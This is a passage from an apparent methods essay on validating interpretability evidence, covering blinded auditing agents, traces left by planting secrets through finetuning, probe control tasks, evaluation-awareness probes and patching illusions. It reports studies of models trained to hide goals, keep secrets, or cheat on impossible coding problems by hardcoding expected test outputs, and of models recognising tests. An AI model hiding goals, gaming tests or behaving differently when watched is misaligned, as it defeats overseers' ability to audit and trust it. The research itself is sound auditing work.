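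The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used another model to write many openings for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall. One target model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only reproduced the expected test results. The autoencoder's output included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which Sheshadri and colleagues describe as directly related to the hidden behaviour. But the agent didn't know what it was looking for, so it asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for this cheating.

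A researcher who knew about the cheating could easily have counted that feature as a success for the autoencoder. But the example does not measure the effect of hindsight, because a more capable agent might have made the connection. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often used their tools poorly.

Sparse autoencoders did help a blinded agent investigate a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified the model's behaviour in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 by conversation alone. However, the researchers who decided how to filter the agent's evidence were not blinded. They had developed the tools on 12 models, including this one, and had compared versions of each tool by how much the output indicated about behaviours they already knew.

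Early evidence can also give a blinded auditor an expectation. Some agents received summaries of conversations between the target and an automated tester called Petri. These agents questioned the target about a third as often as agents without the summaries, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as a desire for self-preservation. Agents without the summaries almost never considered self-preservation.

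### Traces of the planting

Planting a secret in a model can leave traces that make it unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models given extra training on a narrow subject. They gave each model 10,000 unrelated texts, averaged its activations at the first five tokens, and subtracted the activations of the same model before the extra training. They then used Patchscopes and the logit lens to turn the differences into words. For one model, which had acquired a preference for cats from training on only sequences of numbers, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

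An agent based on GPT-5 received these readouts, along with text that the model produced when the researchers added the differences to its activations. The agent identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of cases, with no hint of the subject and only five questions to ask the model. The best agent without the readouts managed 39%, even with 50 questions. The language models that graded the agents had access to the correct answers, so their grading may have been lenient. Slight leniency can't explain so large a gap, particularly as the same rubrics applied to both kinds of agent.

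The cause seems to be repetition. If every training text concerns baking, a model can improve its predictions by always favouring baking, even on text about something else. Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten on the subject clearly weakened the traces, and with equal amounts, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the broad subject. In some models, the added text also made the training less effective. Ordinary training as a chat assistant, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none.

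This problem affected a study of models that keep secrets, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained some models to give hints about a secret word without revealing it, and others to know the user's gender but deny it. A smaller model had to guess the secret from a conversation, with or without a readout. In an early draft, traces left by the training made readouts work unrealistically well on the secret-word models. The researchers then retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated conversation as secret-related text.

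Readouts still helped the auditor in most tests, though less than making the model begin its reply with words such as "My secret is". As a control, the study also gave the auditor readouts from the same model before it had learned the secret. These usually didn't help and sometimes misled the auditor, so the auditor was probably not just guessing from the conversation or the form of the readouts. However, the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, which someone investigating an unfamiliar model would not.

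If a method finds a planted secret, that is weak evidence that it would find an aim the model acquired during ordinary training. A failure is more informative, because a method that misses a secret with conspicuous traces will probably miss a subtler one.

### Hiding the results from the analyst

Even after blinded readers have finished, the person who analyses their answers can favour the expected result, because people tend to keep looking for mistakes until a result looks right. Physicists guard against this by disguising the data, a method Robert MacCoun and Saul Perlmutter recommend to other fields in *Blind analysis* (2015). A program or a colleague might add a secret number to every measurement or swap the labels of the conditions. The analysts use the disguised data to decide which cases to exclude, which corrections to make and when to stop looking for errors. They then remove the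 disguise and accept the result.

The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, which measures the magnetism of a subatomic particle, relied on a precise clock. Two people outside the team slightly changed the clock's rate and kept the new rate secret. In 2021, after completing the analysis, the team learned the rate and found that its result agreed with an earlier measurement from another laboratory. The analysts could not have adjusted their analysis to produce that agreement, because they did not know their own result until they learned the rate.

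A researcher who studies word lists could have a program shuffle the expected concepts among the prompts, so that the list from a prompt about spiders might be scored against "Paris". The researcher would use the shuffled pairs to decide how many words to include, which layers to search and whether "tarantula" counts as "spider". They would then restore the true pairs to get the result. This works only if the researcher does not read the lists, since anyone who sees "web" and "silk" can guess that the list belongs with "spider".

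### A matching test from start to finish

This hypothetical design needs no special equipment. A researcher wants to know whether word lists from the middle of a model indicate which two-step question the model is processing. The researcher writes 40 questions with different intermediate concepts, and uses other questions to choose one layer and position in advance. A program extracts the top ten words for each of the 40. A reader who had no part in these choices then sees each list beside four prompts in random order and picks the prompt the list came from.

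Someone who guesses will get 10 right on average. The chance of reaching 18 is small:

chance of at least 18 correct = sum, for k from 18 to 40, of C(40, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(40 − k) ≈ 0.005

Here C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are correct. The researcher therefore sets 18 as the pass mark before anyone reads a list.

In the background section's invented example, the informed and blinded readers both had a sensitivity of about 1. A reader with that sensitivity chooses correctly among four options about 55% of the time, whatever the reader's criterion. Both readers would average 22 out of 40 and pass about nine times in ten.

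The decoys, the three wrong prompts beside each list, should resemble the correct prompt. If the decoys for the spider list were about Paris, violins and taxes, the reader could pick the correct prompt just by noticing that the words had to do with animals. Better decoys would ask for the number of legs on the insect that makes honey, the number on the animal that barks, and the number of arms on the sea animal that squirts ink. The answer to the octopus question is also 8, so the reader couldn't identify the spider question from the word "eight" alone. Each of the 40 prompts should also serve as a decoy for other lists, so that readers can't learn which prompts tend to be correct.

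Words copied from the prompt can reveal the answer. If the list contains "webs", the reader will choose the prompt about webs whether or not the model has identified a spider. The program should remove every word that appears in any of the four prompts, including other forms such as "web", and replace them with the next words in the ranking. Removing only the words of the true prompt, or leaving gaps, would create a new clue. Associated words such as "silk" may still reveal the prompt, so the researcher also needs a text-only baseline, which measures how well a reader could do with words that another model suggests from the prompt alone.

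Several checks can show whether the blinding has worked:

- **Prompts without lists.** Another group sees the four prompts but no list and guesses which is the true one. If they do much better than 25%, something about the true prompts gives them away, such as more natural wording.
- **Lists from elsewhere.** The researcher secretly replaces some lists with ones from unrelated texts. Readers should choose the supposedly correct prompt for these lists about a quarter of the time.
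- **Questions afterwards.** Readers report which words decided each choice and what they think the study is meant to show. If most of them relied on "silk", they may have matched the list to "webs" without any sign of a spider.

Two readers should judge the same lists independently. Suppose that one gets 22 right and the other 19, and that they choose the same prompt for 26 of the 40 lists, or 65%. Since they would agree on about 25% by chance, a common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

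kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.65 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.53

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Paulo and Belrose instead correlated two readers' scores for each of 40 features and found a correlation of 0.87. This correlation measures whether both readers found the same features easy, but not whether they gave the same answers.

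The readers' shared mistakes deserve attention too. Suppose that 16 of the 26 agreements were correct and 10 were wrong, and that both readers were therefore wrong about the same 15 lists, including these 10. If they had chosen among the wrong prompts at random, they would have agreed on about five of the 15. Agreeing on 10 suggests that some lists fit a decoy better than the true prompt. The model may have represented something the researcher didn't expect, or the decoy may share a misleading association with the list.

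### Does blinding waste expertise?

A blinded reader may miss things that an informed one would recognise. Someone who didn't know the email assistant's story, for example, might have dismissed "black" and "ext" as fragments. If "blackmail" and "extortion" were the right interpretation, blinding would have hidden a real finding.

A blinded reader must not know the facts of the case but can still be an expert in the subject. A biologist can read word lists from a model that is processing a protein sequence without knowing which protein it is, and will understand far more of them than a novice. The researcher should recruit readers who know the subject but had no part in choosing the prompts. If novices fail to match the lists to the prompts, that is weak evidence that the lists contain no information.

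Forensic scientists go further by giving experts the context in stages. Dan Krane and colleagues proposed this for DNA evidence in 2008 and called it sequential unmasking. The analyst interprets the sample from the crime scene and records the conclusions before seeing the suspect's DNA profile. Otherwise, the profile could influence which faint signals in the sample the analyst treats as real.

Research on fingerprints shows why the written record matters. Bradford Ulery and colleagues (2015) asked 170 examiners to mark the details they saw in a print of the kind found at crime scenes, then compare it with a clear print from a known person. In about 90% of the comparisons where examiners concluded that the prints matched, they had added or removed details after seeing the clear print. Many of these changes may have been improvements, because a clear print can draw attention to something real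 in a smudged one. But without the first set of marks, nobody could tell which details the examiner had seen before looking at the clear print.

The same procedure would work for word lists. A specialist would first see only the list and write down which concepts it suggests, then see the four prompts and choose one. Finally, the specialist would learn the true prompt and its intended answer, and could add a new interpretation but not change the earlier ones. If "blackmail" appeared only at this last stage, the researcher would treat it as a hypothesis to test on new prompts. The researcher would count only the first two stages as blinded evidence.

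For some lists, the researcher could reveal a false answer at the last stage. If specialists found "octopus" in the spider list when told it was the answer, as readily as they found "spider" when told the truth, being told an answer would have made them more lenient but not more accurate. If they accepted the true answers and rejected most of the false ones, there would be more reason to trust their use of context.

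Staging works less well when the readout reveals the prompt. Descriptions from natural language autoencoders often quote the target model's input, so a specialist can work out the question and its answer at the first stage. Removing the quotations might also remove the passages that made the description useful.

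## Which controls separate the model's representation from the properties of the task?

A blinded reader can correctly find "spider" in a word list and still learn little about how the model reached its answer, because the word "webs" in the prompt may be enough to make "spider" appear. Blinding removes the reader's expectations but not this effect of the prompt, so researchers also need matched controls, which are comparison cases that share every property of the test case except the one the claim is about.

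Controls for prompt format have weakened the evidence for the popular claim that a probe can detect from a model's activations whether the model recognises a test. When a researcher rewrote ordinary requests in the format of benchmark questions, a standard probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. Interventions also need controls, because they can change an answer through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

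### Changing the question or the words

One control for the spider prompt keeps its words but asks a different question. The prompt 'The number of words in "the legs on the animal that spins webs" is' has the same answer, 8, but the model can reach it by counting, without knowing which animal spins webs. If "spider" appears just as often in the lists from this prompt, the need to identify the animal does not explain why it appears.

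This would not prove that the model fails to represent spiders. It may identify the animal whenever it reads "the animal that spins webs", as a person would, even when nobody asks about it. "Spider" would then be a correct reading of the model's representation for both prompts, but not evidence that the model uses the concept to answer.

The opposite control keeps the concept but changes the words. "The number of legs on the animal that frightened Little Miss Muffet is" refers to a spider without mentioning webs. If "spider" appears here too, the word "webs" can't be the only cause. The nursery rhyme is itself associated with spiders, so researchers need several descriptions with few words in common.

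Researchers can also compare the questions the model gets right with those it gets wrong. If "spider" appears as often before wrong answers as before right ones, it does little to explain the model's success. But a model can identify the spider and still get the number of legs wrong, so researchers should also ask it directly which animal the prompt describes. If it can't name the animal but the lists contain "spider" anyway, the word is more likely to come from an association with the prompt's wording.

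### How much does the question add?

Suppose that a researcher writes 100 two-step questions, 100 prompts that use the same words to ask something else, and 100 unrelated prompts. A program checks one layer and position for the intermediate concept, with these invented results:

| Prompts | Lists that contain the concept |
|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 70% |
| Same words, different question | 55% |
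| Unrelated | 5% |

The two-step questions produce the concept 65 percentage points more often than the unrelated prompts do. But the words account for 50 of those points, and the need to work out the concept for only 15.

Even the 15 points are uncertain. With n prompts of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, is about:

p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

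= 0.15 ± 1.96 × √[(0.70 × 0.30)/100 + (0.55 × 0.45)/100] ≈ 0.15 ± 0.13

The question might therefore add from 2 to 28 points. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points would take about 700 prompts of each kind.

Pairing each two-step question with a control that uses the same words narrows the interval for the difference. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, the concept appears for both prompts in 50, only for the two-step question in 20, only for the control in 5, and for neither in 25. The rates are still 70% and 55%, but the interval is now about 6 to 24 points.

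The same figures show that a single match barely distinguishes a two-step question from its control. If a list is equally likely to come from either, finding the concept in it raises the probability that the question produced it from 0.50 to only 0.56. If the alternative were an unrelated prompt instead of the control, the probability would rise to 0.93.

### Probes that can learn arbitrary labels

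A probe raises a different problem, because it can learn a task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, an early language model. Their probes assigned each word in a sentence one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising which label belongs to which word.

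selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A simple linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, giving a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe scored 97.3% on parts of speech but 92.8% on random labels, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

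Later researchers criticised the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that it differs too much from real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same label in the control, so the paper concludes that the best probe for the control simply memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Its prompt-based method scored 74.48% on them, just 19.80 points below its score on parts of speech, although other tests had suggested that this method learned less on its own than the alternatives. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how briefly the labels can be described using the activations, and reports that this works without adjusting the probe to make it selective.

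Researchers still use control tasks and have adapted them to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to success when patched (copied) into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. As a control, the study shuffles the success labels among activations at the same position. It compares the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. The real probes beat the control by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

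A probe can show high selectivity without detecting the property in question if it detects another property that varies with it. Barez and colleagues therefore overstate what selectivity shows when they describe it as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. Suppose that every spider prompt in the training data mentions webs. A probe that detects only "webs" would score well on the spider labels and badly on random ones, so it would look selective. Random labels can reveal that a probe memorises, but revealing this problem requires prompts that mention spiders without webs or webs without spiders.

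### Swaps that should and should not work

Interventions also need comparisons. Swapping "spider" for "ant" should change the model's answer from 8 legs to 6, but the change alone doesn't show its cause. The swap might push the model directly towards "6", or disturb it so much that its answer becomes unpredictable. Two more swaps would help separate these explanations.

| Swap and prompt | Model uses "spider" | "Spider" plays no part | Swap pushes directly towards "6" | Any swap disrupts the answer |
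|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Spider" for "ant", legs question | 6 | 8 | 6 | Unpredictable |
| "Spider" for "ant", word count | 8 | 8 | 6 | Unpredictable |
| "Violin" for "trumpet", legs question | 8 | 8 | 8 | Unpredictable |

The researcher should also swap the answer, "8" for "6", at each layer. If the model identifies the animal first, the animal swap should take effect at earlier layers than the answer swap. In the Jacobian-lens experiments on Claude, swaps of intermediate concepts took effect at earlier layers than swaps of answers.

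### Does the model know that it is being tested?

These controls matter especially for claims that a model privately recognises a test. The evaluators usually wrote the scenario and know it is artificial, so they may read words such as "fictional" or "scenario" as signs that the model is suspicious. Tests also tend to look different from ordinary requests, so a probe can tell them apart by surface features without detecting whether the model recognises a test.

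*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) tested a probe on datasets for studying deception and found that it classified most of them as test-like. The paper infers that models probably perceive these datasets as tests, so evaluations that use them may work less well than intended. But the probe would give the same result if it had learned only what tests usually look like.

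Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied format and test status separately. She took multiple-choice and maths questions from standard benchmarks and ordinary requests from users, matched for length. She had another model rewrite suitable requests as benchmark-style questions, and used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as tests in a casual format. She trained a standard probe on Llama 3.1 8B using only the benchmark questions and ordinary requests, and another probe using all four kinds of prompt.

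| Prompts | Intended status | Standard probe: "test" | Probe trained on all four: "test" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary requests | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The standard probe evidently tracked format rather than formal language. It classified almost none of the requests as tests when the rewriting made their tone academic but kept their structure. However, the size of the effect depended on details of the rewriting. Before Devbunova removed answers that the rewriting model had accidentally added, the probe had labelled between 55% and 70% of the multiple-choice versions as tests.

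The last column is less convincing than it looks because the researcher trained and tested the second probe on different prompts from the same four sources. The probe could have learned to recognise dialogue lines and machine-rewritten requests instead of anything about being tested. An opening line from a dialogue also gives a model little reason to suspect a test. It would be better to train the probe on some sources and test it on others. The study shows that the standard method can detect format instead of test status, but it does not show that the second probe detects test status or that models have no representation of it.

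Even when the examples used to build a probe are controlled, the test data can reintroduce differences between tasks. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes from 16 pairs of prompts with contrasting framings, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In each of six models, the probe at the best layer separated real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. But those two sets also differ in format and subject, so the probes may be detecting those differences. Even the controlled pairs may produce a direction that represents the word "evaluator" rather than the idea of being evaluated.

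The probe's scores correlated only weakly with a judge's ratings of whether the model mentioned being tested. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models the highest correlation was lower than for random directions. At least 93.9% of each model's responses were rated zero, which left little variation to predict, so the weak correlation isn't strong evidence that the probe was wrong. When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards the test side of the probe's direction, Qwen3 8B and two Olmo models produced more text about tests. This shows that steering along the direction can make a model talk about tests, but it doesn't show that the models suspected a test beforehand.

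Methods that describe representations in sentences face the same difficulty. Anthropic reports that its natural language autoencoders indicated that the model suspected a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of tests for destructive coding, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. Ordinary conversations are a poor match for coding problems. The coding sessions mentioned earlier are a closer match, and the method flagged two of 50. With so few sessions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so the evidence of a difference is stronger for the 26% than for the 16%.

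Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested such readings by rewriting the prompts to look more realistic. This helps only if researchers can change the realism without changing much else, which is hard to do. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), automated rewriting of 149 audit scenarios raised a measure of realism from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and signs of test awareness fell in all four models examined, though less clearly in GPT-5.5. But concerning behaviour rose in three of the models and fell in GPT-5.5. According to the study, the new scenarios prompted different behaviour, so the rewriting had changed more than realism.

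A fuller test would vary the task and its environment separately. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes what a model has to do from how realistic the environment is, such as the replies from users and software tools. It uses the institute's own coding sessions with Claude as examples of real use. Researchers could give a model the same real coding task in a realistic environment and in an obviously simulated one, then do the same with an artificial task. A reading that changed only with the task would reflect a property of the task, even if an evaluator called it suspicion.

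### An average can hide where an effect occurs

An intervention can work on average without working for every kind of prompt. For example, swapping an intermediate concept might change the answer as expected in 35 of 50 questions. The concept might influence answers across topics, or it might fully determine the answers to 35 questions about animals and have no effect on 15 about countries. The average is 70% in both cases, but in the second case the researcher should limit the claim to questions about animals.

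*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, describes two real examples. In the Mary and John task described earlier, an intervention on a sparse-autoencoder feature suggested that the feature was important for the whole task, but its activations showed that it was involved in only one of the two orders of names. In the second example, adding a direction to a model's activations seemed to shift its answers smoothly as intended, but it shifted them the opposite way on a significant share of the individual questions.

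The note recommends reporting the variation between examples as well as the average. It also warns against searching for a split of the data that makes the result look tidy. If someone notices after the experiment that a swap works only for animals, they need to test that pattern on new questions.

### Interventions that open a dormant pathway

Even an intervention that works on every example can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that returns its input. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and then calculates:

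output = (0 × first number) + (2 × second number) + (1 × third number) = x

The first number varies with the input but can't affect the output. The second is called dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output.

With an input of 1, the hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1), and with an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). The output is twice the second number plus the third. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in only the sum of the first two numbers from the run on 5. The sum rises from 1 to 5 while their difference stays at 1, so the hidden numbers become (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. But the intervention didn't change the third number, which normally determines the output. It used the variation in the first number to make the second nonzero.

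Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John task. They used distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as intended. Patching their trained direction in one part of layer 8 reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the whole activation at the same place increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They concluded that the direction had activated a dormant pathway, and they found a much more faithful direction elsewhere in the model.

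Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the test also rejects sound explanations. In the tiny network, patching only the third number correctly changes the output from 1 to 5. Once the part of that direction that does not feed into the output is removed, the patch gives only 1.8, so this direction would also count as an illusion. They also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak, because the trained direction changed the model's choice of name in at most 4.2% of cases, while the model solves the task 91.6% of the time. They would regard well-supported cases as discoveries about the network's hidden structure, not as illusions.

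The reply shows that a large drop after removing part of a direction does not prove an illusion. It is a weaker defense of the GPT-2 direction, because patching the whole activation there had no comparable effect. The low rate of changed answers is also less of a problem than it seems, because several parts of a model may share a job, as Makelov and colleagues had argued, and one part can then matter without changing the final choice by itself. Geiger later co-authored the conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

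Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing the effect of patching any trained direction with the effect of patching the whole activation. To a first approximation, the effects of patching separate parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. If patching one part moves the answer by 3 units and patching the whole moves it by 1, the remaining parts must move it back by about 2. A large effect from one part therefore doesn't show that it carries the concept more cleanly.

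In one example, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the last activation before Qwen2.5-0.5B gives its output on a film review. A trained direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Cross-entropy, the usual training objective for this method, rewards a larger effect. When they changed only the objective, so that it aimed for the effect of the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared. The directions in the Jacobian lens were not trained on the success of swaps, so this problem applies to them less directly.

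The same check would help with the spider question. A researcher could patch the whole activation from a question about an ant's legs into the spider question, at the layer and position of the swap. If the swap changes the answer to 6 but patching the whole activation doesn't move the answer towards 6, the swap may be using a route that the model doesn't normally use there. The check isn't decisive, because a model can spread a concept across several positions, and patching one of them would then have little effect.

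Unnatural activations can also have effects that a single test misses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a small network in which the same change is harmless in one context but alters the output in another. It recommends reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their natural range and repeating the intervention in different contexts.

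### What to write down before looking

Researchers can choose controls, layers and exceptions to suit a result unless they fix them beforehand. For the spider study, a written plan would specify the prompts, the intermediate concepts, the words that count as matches, one layer and position, and the strength of each swap. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) found that the effects of steering Llama 3.1 with sparse-autoencoder features depended heavily on layer, strength and context, so trying many settings gives a researcher many chances to find one that works.

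The plan should state the smallest effect that would support the claim. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations of model behaviour using claims that a particular edit to a prompt will change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. It counts a claim as true if the change is at least 50 points and false if it is at most 15, which separates clear successes from clear failures. *Synthetic Twins* (2026) studied speech recognition, setting its pass marks before computing any results and correcting for the number of tests.

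For 700 pairs of two-step questions and same-word controls, the researcher might write:

| Test | Result that supports the claim | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept appears in the lists | At least 10 points more often for the questions | The whole 95% interval for the difference is below 10 points |
| Swap the concept in the questions | The answer changes as predicted in at least 50% | It does so in fewer than 10% |
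| Make the same swap in the controls | The answer stays the same in at least 90% | It changes to the predicted answer about as often as in the questions |
| Swap an unrelated concept in the questions | The answer stays the same in at least 90% | It changes about as often as with the relevant swap |

These thresholds are illustrative. In the plan, the researcher should justify the thresholds chosen and explain how the test results will be combined. For example, the claim that the model uses the concept might require success in all three swap tests. Failure in the first test alone would count only against the claim that the question makes the concept more readable. A result between the two columns would leave that part of the claim undecided.
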